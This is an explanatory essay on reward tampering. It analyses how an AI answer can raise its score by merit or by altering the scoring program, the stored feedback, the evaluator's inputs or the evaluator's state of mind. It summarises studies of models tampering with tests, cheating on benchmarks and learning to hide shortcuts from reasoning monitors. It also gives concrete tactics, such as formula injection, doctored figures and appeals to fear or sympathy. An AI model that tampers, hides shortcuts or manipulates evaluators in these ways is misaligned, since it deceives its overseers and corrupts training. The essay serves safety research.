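# Legitimate and tampering routes from an AI answer to its score

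## The routes an answer can take to its score

Developers train many AI systems by scoring what they produce. A language model answers a question, and an evaluator (a person, a program or another model) reads or runs the answer and gives it a number. Training then adjusts the model so that answers like the high-scoring ones come up more often. This is called reinforcement learning. A developer can get a similar effect without training by generating many answers and keeping the one with the best score.

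The score stands in for something the developers care about, usually whether the answer is correct and useful. An answer can get a high score by being correct and useful, by putting the evaluator in a generous mood, or by altering the program that computes the score. Each of these causal paths from the answer to the score is a route, and the aim is to have training reward some routes and ignore others. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses "reward tampering" for improper influence on the process that produces the reward. It distinguishes this from gaming, where a system scores well by exploiting a flaw in a scoring rule without changing the rule.

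### One question, one reader

In an invented case, a woman with savings in a small bank asks a model on Monday whether the bank is in trouble. She reads the answer, looks up what she can over the next few days, and on Friday marks the answer from 0 to 10. Her mark then goes through a scoring rule, made up of a marking guide and a small program that corrects for generous markers using a file of earlier marks, the stored feedback. The corrected number is the score, and training reinforces answers that score well. The case covers only this answer and its score, not anything the model does later.

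A causal influence diagram is a way of drawing such a situation. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) starts from an ordinary causal graph, a set of variables joined by arrows that mean "can affect" and never form a loop. It then marks two kinds of variable. A choice node (the paper's term is "decision node") is what the agent picks, and a score node ("utility node") is what the agent tries to make as high as possible on average. All other variables are chance nodes. Arrows into the choice node, usually dotted, are information links, which show what the agent can observe before it chooses.

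In the bank case the choice node is the answer. Information links run into it from the question and from the accounts the bank had already published. Between the answer and the score lie six chance nodes:

- the facts, meaning the bank's actual condition on Friday
- what the reader sees of those facts
- her judgment of the answer's merit
- her own state, meaning her standards, sympathies and patience
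- the scoring rule
- the stored feedback

Suppose the answer can affect all six directly. The facts affect what she sees, which affects her judgment. Her state also affects her judgment, and the stored feedback affects the scoring rule. Her judgment, her state and the scoring rule each affect the score directly.

Tracing every path forward from the answer to the score gives seven routes:

- Answer → judgment → score. This is the merit route: she takes in the answer, finds the reasoning good and marks accordingly.
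- Answer → what she sees → judgment → score. The answer changes the evidence in front of her, for instance by including a doctored table of the bank's losses.
- Answer → facts → what she sees → judgment → score. This is the world route: the answer alarms enough depositors that the bank really is in trouble by Friday, and the answer looks prescient.
- Answer → state → judgment → score. The answer convinces her that rough guesses are the best anyone can do, so she holds it to a lower standard.
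- Answer → state → score. She thinks the answer middling, but it was kind about her worries and she marks it up.
- Answer → scoring rule → score. The answer changes the program that processes her mark.
- Answer → stored feedback → scoring rule → score. The answer changes the file of earlier marks, and the program's correction shifts in its favour.

An arrow does not imply wrongdoing. An honest link to the bank's real accounts also changes what she sees, along the same arrows as the doctored table. Gaming has no route of its own either. If she always gives long answers a high mark, a padded answer gets one through the merit route.

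Which arrows exist depends on the set-up. If the answer is plain text and only the woman reads it, it cannot touch the program or the file, and two of the seven routes disappear. But if somebody pastes the answers into the spreadsheet that computes the scores, and the spreadsheet runs any text that begins with an equals sign as a formula, then even a plain-text answer has an unintended arrow to the scoring rule.

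A single evaluator can be open to several of these routes at once. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), a model trained to persuade a judge argued the prosecution's side of a case. It cited three exhibits that did not exist and made up a handwriting expert, which falsified the judge's view of the facts. It tried to change the judge's standards by claiming that one piece of evidence should by itself shift the burden of proof towards the prosecution. It also insisted that guilt was at least 98% probable with no room for error, which only put pressure on the judge. This exchange ran over several rounds, but one long answer could easily contain all of these tactics.

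Evidence also supports the arrow from the reader's state to the score. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) reports that users' ratings of language models reflect their expectations more than the models' performance. The experimenters created those expectations by assigning participants to different framings, so the result does not establish how much an answer alone can change a reader's state. The same study shows how loosely judges can agree on merit. A model acting as judge correlated with the consensus of three human raters at 0.575 on image generation but only 0.171 on an outreach task and 0.156 on inventing acronyms, and overall the humans agreed with one another about as well as the model agreed with them. When merit is that hard to judge, other influences can have more effect on the score.

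### When a route gives the model something to gain

A route matters for training if using it raises the score. The standard way to make this precise is the instrumental control incentive, from *Agent Incentives* (2021). Loosely, an agent has this incentive on a variable if its choice can influence the variable and doing so could raise its score.

Both conditions are needed. An easier question would raise the model's average score, but the answer can't change the question. Earlier work counted cases like this as incentives. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, objected that under the older definition a chess program always has an incentive for its opponent to resign immediately, even if it has no way to make that happen.

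The exact definition works by a swap. In the version that Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, his Oxford doctoral thesis, gives, one holds fixed whatever the model observed before answering. Call the variable of interest W and the score S. Let d be some alternative answer, and let W(d) be the value W would have taken if the model had answered d. There is an instrumental control incentive on W if, for every optimal way of answering,

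E[S with W set to W(d)] ≠ E[S]

where E stands for the expected value. Everything else stays as the model's actual answer made it.

Suppose the best-scoring answer to the woman's question gives correct figures and compliments her on her caution, and that it averages 9. Now suppose the figures and everything else stay the same, but she has the state of mind she would have had after a plain answer without the compliment. If the average drops to 7, two of the nine points came through her state of mind, and the model has an incentive to influence it. *Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, describes this test by giving the agent two copies of its decision. One affects the world only through a variable W, which here is her state of mind, and the other affects it in all other ways. If changing the first copy changes the score, there is an incentive on W.

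Because the condition must hold "for every optimal way of answering", there is no incentive on W if the model has even one optimal way of answering for which no such swap changes the average. The model can then do as well as possible without help from W.

*Agent Incentives* gives a way to tell from the graph alone, without running the swap, where incentives are possible. A diagram with a single choice allows an instrumental control incentive on a variable if and only if the variable lies on a directed path from the choice to the score. The score itself trivially qualifies because the end of the path counts.

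In the bank case the test picks out all six chance nodes. The facts lie on the world route, what she sees lies on that route and the one with the doctored table, and her judgment lies on four of the seven. Her state, the scoring rule and the stored feedback each lie on a path as well. The question and the old accounts do not, since they come before the answer. What she does with her savings on Saturday, after she has marked, is also excluded. The answer may well cause her to move her money that day, but no arrow leads from Saturday back to the score. Carey's separate term "impact incentive" also covers such side effects, which an optimal agent brings about without profiting from them. Timing matters here, because if she moves her money on Wednesday and enough others do the same, the withdrawals are part of the world route.

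### What the diagram can rule out

One half of the test's proof covers the case where no directed path runs from the answer through W to the score. Then either the answer cannot affect W, so W(d) is W, or W cannot affect the score. Either way, the swap doesn't change the score, so there is no incentive, whatever numbers are attached to the arrows.

For the other half, Carey, Langlois and colleagues construct an example in which every variable is 0 or 1, each variable on the path copies the one before it, and all the others stay at 0. The score then equals the choice, so the only optimal choice is 1. If W is instead set to the value it would have had under the choice 0, the score falls from 1 to 0, so there is an incentive on W.

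But this shows only that some situation with that graph has the incentive. The situation at hand may not, because an arrow means that one thing can depend on another, not that it does. The woman might mark from a checklist so strict that her mood never affects the score, and the diagram would still have an arrow from her state to her score. This is why Everitt and colleagues, in the reward-tampering paper, hold that a diagram can establish the absence of such goals but never their presence. Finding out whether an incentive exists, and whether a particular model responds to it, requires measurement. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), which classes this whole style of analysis as descriptive, makes the related point that an incentive has no effect on behaviour unless it enters the agent's decision problem.

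A diagram can wrongly rule something out if it omits an arrow that should be there, as the spreadsheet example suggests. Proxies are another weakness. Carey, Langlois and colleagues warn that the lack of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable moves along with it. Suppose a developer somehow removes the incentive to influence the woman's sympathies but leaves one to influence how long she spends reading. If warm answers keep her reading, training will still favour warm answers.

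The choice of nodes also matters. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) note in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* that the modeller can usually split a variable into several or merge several into one. If the modeller merges the woman's judgment and her state into a single node called "the reader", the merit route can't be distinguished from flattery. Carey gives a harder example, from a system that acts over two steps. If the modeller draws the whole learning system as the agent, the future state of its environment lies on a path to its reward. If the agent is only the inner part that picks the action with the highest estimated value, the effect on the future state becomes a side effect, even though the physical system is the same. Carey regards this sensitivity to how the system is drawn as an open problem.

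The test also does not measure how much a route changes the score. It returns the same yes for a compliment that adds a tenth of a point and for a rewritten scoring program that always outputs 10.

### Why "optimize" fits a model that no longer receives scores

The discussion so far treats the model as something that picks answers in order to score well, but a deployed language model often receives no scores. Its developers have frozen its parameters, and the woman's mark on Friday may never be used.

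Everitt and colleagues, in the paper on safety frameworks, concede that the agent's goal is then "a kind of fiction". They defend it because it predicts well, since the frozen model still acts as if it were optimizing the reward it had during training. If complimentary answers scored higher in training, each adjustment made compliments a little more likely, and the tendency remains when the adjustments stop. This can happen without the model having any information about how answers are scored. The philosopher Daniel Dennett uses the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system by treating it as if it had goals. Economists similarly study how people respond to incentives without knowing how the brain produces each choice, and *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) applies that approach to AI. It also cites evidence that larger models make more consistent choices between pairs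 of options, and observes that recent training for economically useful tasks has made AI systems behave as optimizers.

The fiction is limited because the incentive is defined in terms of optimal answers, and real training stops well short of the optimum. If no answer used the spreadsheet trick during training, training could not reinforce it, and the frozen model will have no learned tendency to use it. So an incentive is best read as a pressure that would come to shape the answers of a capable enough system trained for long enough. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues add that the stance is less useful for some other worries, such as inputs that an attacker designs to confuse an imperfect system.

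### Merit runs through belief

The reader's judgment is the most awkward of the variables that the test picks out in the bank case, because she has to take in the answer to mark it on its merits. On Monday she did not know whether the bank was in trouble. By Friday, if the answer was any good, she believed that the bank's bad loans had doubled last year, that its reserves would probably cover them, and that the answer's reasoning from the figures was sound. If we split the judgment node into her beliefs about the bank and her verdict on the answer, the merit route becomes answer → beliefs → verdict → score. Her beliefs then lie on a directed path from choice to score, so by the test they are in the same position as her mood.

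The obvious remedy for the route through her mood is to remove the incentive to use it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose to do this with training goals that count an action's effect on the score only along chosen routes. Their main example is a system that recommends content to users. They prefer giving it no systematic incentive to manipulate people's preferences to giving it an incentive to encourage the "right" ones. Carey draws one path from the posts straight to the user's clicks and another through the user's changed opinions. The approach makes sense for a recommender, because designers can drop the path through opinions and still have a system that earns clicks by suiting the tastes people already have.

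A model that answers questions has no such spare path. If an answer changes none of the woman's beliefs, she hasn't learned even what it claims, so she has no basis for a score. There is a partial exception if she already has the bank's confidential figures, because she can check the answer against them without changing her view of the bank. Even then, she forms beliefs about what the answer says and that it matches the figures. Most people, though, ask questions because they don't have the figures.

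So an answer that convinces her with true figures she can look up and one that convinces her with invented figures both work by changing what she believes about the bank, and both can earn a 9. A ban on influencing her beliefs would stop the model from using invented figures, but it would also stop the model from informing her. If only one of these answers deserves its 9, the difference must lie in how each answer changed her beliefs, since both affect the score by changing them.

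## Tampering with the scoring rule, the feedback or the inputs

An answer that persuades a reader with invented figures breaks a condition that the designers of the scoring relied on. Everitt and colleagues base their definition of tampering on such conditions in the reward-tampering paper. They distinguish the rule that the designers intend from the implemented rule, which is the program or procedure that produces the scores. The designers assume, often without saying so, that certain conditions will hold, and that under those conditions the implemented rule matches the intended one or will come to match it as people correct it. Typical conditions are that the system leaves the program's source code alone and does not interfere with the feedback that trains it. A system tampers with the implemented rule if it influences that rule by making one of these conditions fail.

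The developer of the woman's scoring program assumes that an answer pasted into the spreadsheet stays text. An answer that breaks this assumption by running as a formula and altering the calculation tampers with the scoring rule. The developer also assumes that the file of earlier marks holds only marks that readers gave. An answer that gets made-up marks into the file tampers with the feedback.

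Input tampering has a parallel definition. A rule can use only observations, so designers rely on some relation between those observations and the facts that matter. They allow the relation to vary a little, as when a robot turns its head and its camera shows something else. Input tampering pushes the relation outside the range they meant to allow. The definition has to concern the facts relevant to the task, because the relation between the observations and the world as a whole can stay intact during tampering. If someone holds a photograph in front of a camera, the camera still shows whatever is in front of it. Similarly, the woman's screen accurately displays a doctored table of losses, but the tampering has broken the relation between the bank's losses and what she sees of them.

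These definitions refer to what designers assumed, so a description of causes and effects alone is not enough to identify tampering. If the developer had wanted answers to contain working formulas, the same pasted text would be an ordinary answer.

Gaming also earns an undeserved score, but all the designers' conditions still hold, and the rule is just worse than they thought. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) had language models choose the moves in a set of small grid worlds that other researchers built in 2017 to study AI safety. One grid is a boat race that rewards stepping onto arrow squares. GPT-5-mini stepped onto an arrow, stepped back, stepped on again, and stopped making progress around the course. The rule ran as written and the view of the grid was accurate, so this is gaming. It was also ineffective, since GPT-5-mini averaged 9.43 on the visible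 reward while Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed its laps, averaged 24.07.

Everitt and colleagues class input tampering as a special kind of gaming, because it makes a rule give the wrong score without changing the rule. But the distinction from other gaming matters because the repairs differ. A better rule fixes other gaming, but it still gives the wrong score if it works from a doctored table. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, also separates tampering from exploiting loopholes, but classes tampering as deception. That fits a doctored table better than a rewritten scoring program, which raises the score whether or not anyone is deceived.

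### Rocks and diamonds, twice

The reward-tampering paper illustrates both problems with a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. The designers want diamonds but no rocks in a goal area. Unlike a model that gives one answer, the agent makes many moves and collects a reward at each step.

In one version of the grid, two numbers stored on squares of the grid itself determine the reward:

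reward = D × (diamonds in the goal area) + K × (rocks in the goal area)

The designers intend D = 1 and K = −1. At the start the two values are swapped, so the rule rewards rocks. If the agent visits the user's square, both numbers reset to their intended values. Each number also has its own square, and stepping on it flips the number between −1 and +1. The designers require that the agent not walk around the user or visit the number squares.

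Suppose one diamond and two rocks are within reach. An agent that meets the user and then moves the diamond into place, as intended, gets a reward of 1 per step from then on. If it dodges the user and pushes in only the rocks, it gets 2 per step. If it sets both numbers to +1, all three objects count and it can get 3 per step, so an agent that maximizes the reward it observes will do this. The incentive comes from the path that leads from an early move, through the stored numbers, to later rewards. The designers wanted the agent to earn its reward along the other path, by moving the right objects.

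In the other version the numbers are fixed, but the agent sees only the four tiles to its upper right, and the rule counts the diamonds in the latest view of the goal area. One special square adds a fake diamond to a tile of the view, like a small picture taped to the lens, and another adds a fake rock. The fakes stay in the view as the agent moves, and adding a fifth clears them all. The agent gets the highest observed reward by adding four fake diamonds and then going to the goal area, where the rule counts four diamonds regardless of where the real one is.

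Current language models sometimes behave similarly without any training on the grid. Another grid that Çağatan and Zhao reran rewards an agent for tomatoes that look watered, and one square makes all of them look watered. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 on the visible reward but only 3.41 on the hidden measure of its actual performance. GPT-4.1-mini had a similar gap, while Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both. Çağatan and Zhao describe the gaps as consistent with exploiting the observation channel. Their prompts didn't state the purpose of the game, so a model could have stepped onto the square without knowing that it was meant to water the tomatoes. To test whether this ambiguity mattered, they told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps in the boat race. Its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96, still far below the 48.42 that the Thinking model scored without the hint, so ambiguity explains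 only part of the poor performance there.

### What carries over to one answer

In the grid, the agent changes the numbers on one move and benefits on later ones. A single answer has no later moves, so it has to change the rule and then be scored by the changed rule. The spreadsheet trick works because the formula runs while the program is computing that answer's score.

False inputs carry over more easily to the case of the model and the woman, which lacks a restraint present in the grid. The agent in the grid sees through the same camera that supplies the rule, so fake diamonds spoil its own view, which it may need to find its way. Everitt and colleagues expect a stronger incentive to tamper when the agent and the rule get their observations separately, as the model and the woman do. A model that doctors a table of losses can still have the real figures, so it loses no information.

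Whether an answer can raise its score by tampering with feedback depends on timing. Once the program has computed Friday's score, nothing the answer does to the file of earlier marks can raise that score. Tampering with the file can work in two situations. In the first, the program updates its correction from the file after the answer arrives but before it computes the score, as in the bank case. In the second, the developer credits the answer with later scores as well as its own, for instance by adding up a week of marks and reinforcing everything the model did that week. If the developer instead fixes the correction on Sunday and credits each answer only with its own mark, Monday's answer can't affect its score through the file.

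An answer might still corrupt the file by accident in that last arrangement, and later answers would then receive inflated scores. Training would reinforce those later answers, but nothing would reinforce the earlier answer for corrupting the file.

### Remedies for a rule that the agent can change

The simplest remedy is for the agent to rate all the futures it imagines by its current scoring rule. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this in 2007 for programs that can rewrite any part of their own code, including the part that scores them. A future in which the agent has set both numbers to 1 gets no higher rating for that, because the agent rates it using the present numbers. Its choice can't affect the rule used for the rating, which was already in place before it chose.

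An agent that acts repeatedly can still have a problem, because at the next step it will use whatever rule is then in place. Everitt and colleagues describe two ways of handling this. An agent that takes the later change into account has an incentive to keep its present rule, so that its later self pursues the same goal. In the grid, it avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. An agent that plans as if it would always follow the present rule has no incentive to protect or alter that rule. It passes the user, receives the correction and gathers diamonds. Which design is better depends on whether the designers care more about protecting the rule from accidents or about being able to change it.

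Both results assume that the rule is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people can read the rule, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. Both results also assume that the reward depends on the state of the world and not on what the rule later becomes. For the agent that plans around later changes, the rule must also carry no information about how the world will develop. Otherwise, the agent might alter the rule just to learn something from the user's reaction.

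For a single answer, the two designs do not differ, because there is no later self to worry about. The developer can copy the marking guide, the program and the correction on Monday and use that copy to produce Friday's mark. But the original idea concerns an agent that rates imagined futures, whereas ordinary training reinforces whatever number the machine outputs. The copy therefore protects the mark only if the answer cannot alter the copy. If the developer finds an honest mistake in the guide on Wednesday, the Monday copy will still contain it.

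Another approach, called uninfluenceable learning, lets people keep correcting the rule but removes the agent's influence on where the corrections lead. Everitt and colleagues describe two forms. In direct learning, the agent treats the intended rule as a fixed but unknown fact and the user's feedback as evidence about it. The agent then benefits from informative feedback and has no use for false feedback, so in the grid it goes to the user as soon as possible. The weakness is that nobody ever observes the intended rule, so the designers have to specify by hand how feedback relates to it. If they get this wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as noise. The agent can also seek information in harmful ways, and the paper gives the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates the user.

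The counterfactual form scores the agent by the rule that would have resulted if the agent had followed some fixed, harmless policy. In the grid, the harmless policy is to walk to the user and stay there. The agent works out that the rule would then have rewarded diamonds, so it collects diamonds. This requires a good causal model of how people update the rule, and the updating has to work the same way in the real and imagined cases.

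For the woman's answer, the developer might correct her mark with the file as it would have been if the model had sent nothing. In practice, that means using only marks from people who never saw the answer. (Decoupled approval, which collects feedback on hypothetical actions, is a related method.) A drawback that the paper describes also applies here. If the answer is so misleading that she complains and the developer tightens the guide, the counterfactual rule leaves out the tightened guide, which exists only because of the answer.

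### Remedies for false inputs

None of these methods deals with fake diamonds. A frozen rule still counts whatever appears on the camera, no matter how well the developer protects the rule. Everitt and colleagues consider two remedies.

A history-based rule scores the whole record of actions and observations instead of the latest view. If some fixed way of acting reliably does the task, a rule exists that rewards only that way of acting, and so never rewards tampering. In the grid, it would reward an agent for going one step up, one step right and then stopping. The proof is valid but has little practical use, because a designer who could write down the right moves would hardly need to train anything. A more useful rule would determine from the record whether the agent had done the task. For the bank answer, the record might show which accounts the model opened and which figures it changed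 while producing the table. But scoring the history can't protect the rule itself, because once an agent has replaced the rule, the old one is no longer there to withhold the reward.

Bill Hibbard suggested in 2012 that the reward should depend on the agent's own beliefs about the world. An agent that has taped four fake diamonds to its lens can remember doing so. If it still believes the real diamond is in the far corner, a reward based on its beliefs gives it nothing for the fakes. In the bank example, the score would depend on what the model believes the losses are, so it would gain nothing from a false table.

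The conditions are demanding. The rule must interpret the agent's internal states correctly, or the agent can game it by entering states that the rule misreads. The agent must not profit from altering the internal model that produces its beliefs, which the paper ensures, as before, by having the agent plan as if its present model would stay in place. And the agent's observations must sometimes reveal how the task is really going, because otherwise nothing ties its beliefs to the facts. A model that sincerely misreads the bank's accounts would still score well under such a rule. For language models, the first condition is the main obstacle, because it requires finding out what a model knows. Researchers call this problem eliciting latent knowledge, and *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) described it as unsolved.

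### Answers that run inside their own grader

Tampering with the scoring rule used to be mostly hypothetical, but it becomes a real possibility when the answer is a program that the grader runs. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, set up the simplest case. They trained two small language models, with three and four billion parameters, on coding problems. Each answer was scored once, by running it against tests that the models had permission to change. No prompt suggested changing them.

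Both models tried to change the tests from the start. These attempts mostly failed, and for a while the models went back to solving the problems. Their coding wasn't good enough to earn much reward on medium and hard problems, and after about 25 training steps they returned to tampering, using a method that worked. Tampering then dominated the rest of training. This happened with all five random seeds.

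To find out why tampering returned, Wu and Tang varied how easily the models could get reward honestly. When the problems were easier, the stronger coder kept solving them and never went back to tampering, but the weaker one did. They then limited how many correct answers could count in each training step, and the tighter the limit, the sooner tampering returned. The merit route and the scoring-rule route therefore compete, and models tamper when honest answers get little reward. This is a bad sign for hard questions, where a correct answer is most valuable.

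Wu and Tang note that taking away the write permission is generally simpler than their own remedy. They found a pattern in the model's internal activity that goes with shortcut-taking, then reduced the reward of answers that showed it strongly. Like a belief-based reward, this relies on the inside of the model instead of what it displays. Penalizing the pattern suppressed tampering more robustly than removing it while the model wrote its answers. They tested only two small models, so it remains unclear whether much larger ones would learn to tamper without showing the pattern.

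Separating the grader from the answer helps only partly. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) examined public runs of multi-step agents on three benchmarks. People judged 456 runs from a pool of more than 31,000 and found cheating in 69% of the 456. The sample includes cheating that testers had provoked as well as cheating that arose by itself, so 69% isn't an estimate of how often agents cheat in general.

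Zheng and colleagues found that running the grader in a separate environment removes most openings for an agent to reach the scoring machinery or protected information. In two of their cases, however, the agent still earned full marks from a properly isolated grader. In one, its submission changed what a trusted check was able to catch. In the other, it copied the answers from a source it wasn't supposed to use, and the grader couldn't detect this because it checked only the submitted file, which was correct. None of the six isolation methods they analysed repairs a criterion that fails to express the purpose of the task, which is the flaw that gaming exploits.

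They also compared ways of detecting cheating in a finished run. A detector that read only the transcript of what the agent wrote and did was 36% accurate. Their own system, which also used records kept by the software around the agent, was 96% accurate. This puts the history-based idea into practice and suggests that something other than the agent should keep the record.

### Evaluators who see only part of the facts

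Human evaluators often lack such records. Until 2024, theoretical work on training from human preferences mostly assumed that evaluators saw everything that happened. Lang and colleagues dropped this assumption. In their main example, an assistant installs software and can keep error messages out of the log. An evaluator who finds a clean log can't tell whether the assistant left the system alone or hid a failed installation. If she takes clean logs as a good sign, training teaches the assistant to hide errors.

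Their formal version gives the evaluator a belief about what happened, based on what she sees, and has her prefer behaviour according to its expected quality under that belief. Let G be the true quality of what the assistant did and G_obs its apparent quality. Training then maximizes the average of G_obs. Two errors are possible:

overestimation = max(0, G_obs − G)

underestimation = max(0, G − G_obs)

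Overestimation minus underestimation always equals G_obs − G, the gap between a behaviour's apparent and true quality. Suppose the behaviour that looks best to the evaluator has lower true quality than the behaviour that is best. It looks at least as good, so its average gap must be larger. The gap can grow only if overestimation rises, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or if underestimation falls at some cost to quality, which they call overjustification.

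Both can happen to the bank answer. Suppose the model leaves out that its figures are two years old, and this inflation leads the woman to take an answer worth 5 for one worth 9. Or suppose a sound answer worth 8 looks like a 6 because it is brief, so the model pads it with justification. The padded answer looks like a 7, but it is also harder to use, so it is now worth 7. The woman ends up judging the answer correctly, but it is worse than the brief one.

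The argument assumes that the evaluator doesn't fully account for how the model behaves. Lang and colleagues point out that if she knew exactly how it behaves and reasoned perfectly, her estimate of its performance would be right on average, even if she observed nothing. They call this case unrealistic. Real evaluators partly account for the model's behavior; for example, someone who has caught an assistant hiding errors will trust clean logs less.

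Lang and colleagues' model also assumes that what the evaluator sees depends only on the state of the world, so the assistant can't simply tell her how things went. They mention, but set aside, cases like a system that manages someone's assets and falsely assures them that the assets are growing. An AI that answers a question is always in the same position as that system, because most of what the woman sees of the bank's condition is the answer itself.

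Lang and colleagues showed that if the developer knows the evaluator's beliefs, her feedback sometimes determines the true quality up to a constant, but in other cases leaves enough ambiguity for arbitrarily bad results. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) generalizes the idea by modelling the concepts an evaluator uses and the features she believes to be present. *RLHS* (2025) criticizes the 2024 analysis for stopping when the interaction ends. It looks at what users go on to decide and uses simulated hindsight in training, so the woman's mark would take into account how her savings fared. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) applies the gap between observed and true reward to agents that act over many steps. The 2024 model also keeps the evaluator's standards fixed, although an answer can change them.

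### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Evaluators can see more if they read a model's written reasoning, the text that many models produce before their answer. The recent evidence about penalties concerns this reasoning, not the answers. In an example that Google published in October 2026, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached a model's reasoning during a training run (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that go with hacking became 26% more common. The share of the model's shortcuts that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the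 end.

For every 100 shortcuts at the start, 89 were mentioned in the reasoning and 11 were not. If the 26% rise reflects a rise in the shortcuts themselves, there would be 126 at the end, with 80 mentioned and 46 not. Someone who counted shortcuts by reading the reasoning would see a drop from 89 to 80 and conclude that things had improved, even though the total had risen.

Reasoning that didn't mention a shortcut also became weaker evidence of an honest answer, even though nobody had altered the channel through which the evaluator read it. If the reasoning behind an honest answer never mentions a shortcut, an honest answer was at first about nine times as likely as a shortcut to come with reasoning that doesn't mention one (1 divided by 0.112). By the end it was less than three times as likely (1 divided by 0.364).

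A penalty for detected shortcuts can train a model to leave them out of its reasoning. Suppose an honest attempt scores 4 on average and a shortcut scores 10, and the developer subtracts 8 whenever a monitor catches a shortcut. The monitor catches 90% of the shortcuts that the reasoning discusses and 10% of those it doesn't. An open shortcut then scores 2.8 on average and a silent one scores 9.2. Without the penalty, both score 10, so training favours neither. With it, training favours silent shortcuts, and honest attempts come second. For honest attempts to score higher than silent shortcuts, the developer would need a penalty above 60 or a monitor that catches far more silent shortcuts.

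In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) analyses the general case of agents that earn reward for finishing a task and lose some when an imperfect monitor catches them breaking a safety rule. If breaking the rule still increases reward after penalties, training can favour treating the rule as an obstacle to get around. More training can then make the agent better at evading the monitor. Baum concludes that improving the monitor helps but doesn't remove the underlying problem. Google's run is more direct evidence than this analysis of incentives. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in Google's run.

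But reasoning can also be uninformative when nobody penalizes it. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three models on three tasks with a faulty reward based only on the output. In one task, the prompt set a word limit and the reward paid for exceeding it. The models learned to write answers up to three times too long while still reasoning about how to stay within the limit. Across the tasks, a second model that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the outputs that exploited the fault. Yan and Hewitt attribute this to models reasoning mainly about their prompts, which did not describe the real reward. When they had a language model infer a description of the reward from the training record and added it to the prompt, detection improved by 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure.

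Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI expect that as models scale, monitoring them by reading their reasoning will become harder, though they call their measures imperfect. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), they found that reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can increase a model's control over its reasoning text. Better base models can also do more without writing any reasoning down.

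Google has responded by not penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning. Outright cheating may also be getting rarer. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. How reassuring this is depends on how the testers detect cheating, since a count based on reasoning text alone would also have fallen in Google's run.

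## Tampering with the evaluator's standards and sympathies

An answer can get a mark it doesn't deserve by changing the person who gives the mark, even when the scoring program runs as written on accurate figures. Suppose the woman has read the answer about her bank and thinks that the figures are right, the sources are missing and the forecast is mostly guesswork. With that opinion, she might give the answer a 5 if she is feeling strict and an 8 if she is feeling generous. An answer on the merit route raises its mark by improving her opinion of it, while evaluator-state tampering changes how she turns the same opinion into a number.

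The swap test for incentives identifies this route if her opinion stays fixed while her state of mind changes. As with the scoring rule, whether the change counts as tampering depends on what the developer assumed, which here is that she would apply her usual standards to the answer. An answer can also change her standards for good reasons. If it correctly explains that outsiders can't know a bank's losses to the nearest million, she is right to stop expecting that precision. Philosophers who study manipulation try to determine which changes of this kind are acceptable.

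An answer can act on at least six parts of her state:

- Strictness: the answer quotes a much worse forecast from another source, and beside it she gives a half-right one an 8.
- Burden of proof: the answer tells her to assume that it is right unless she finds a mistake. She finds none in an hour and gives it a 9, though she hasn't confirmed anything.
- Sympathy: the answer describes how long it spent on the accounts, and she doesn't like to mark it down.
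- Fear: the answer warns that people who doubted advice like this lost their savings, and she is too alarmed to look for weaknesses in it.
- Trust in the system: the answer mentions that bank regulators use the same model, so she checks less than she otherwise would.
- Stake in the result: the answer says that low marks will end the free service she relies on.

Trust affects how carefully the evaluator checks an answer before she forms an opinion of it. Sympathy and a stake in the result can still change her score after she has made up her mind.

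### Same answers, different instructions

The clearest way to show that an evaluator's state affects the score is to keep the answers the same and change the evaluator, which is easy to do with model judges by editing their instructions. In *SLMJury* (2026), a small judge, LLaMA-3.1-8B, did 10.2% worse when it was instructed to be lenient, because it began to accept wrong solutions that came with plausible reasoning. The best judges' results hardly changed. Qwen3-14B's varied by only 0.08% across six instructed personalities.

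A judge that resists a change of tone may still follow a change in the stated standard. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) gave judges the same items with a stricter and a looser threshold for calling something unsafe. Claude-Haiku changed its verdict on 32% of the items and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 70.5%. The changes were almost always from unsafe to safe, and both judges changed more often on ambiguous items. A judge should follow a looser threshold when the developer sets it, but this becomes a weakness if an answer can state a looser threshold in its own text and the judge adopts it.

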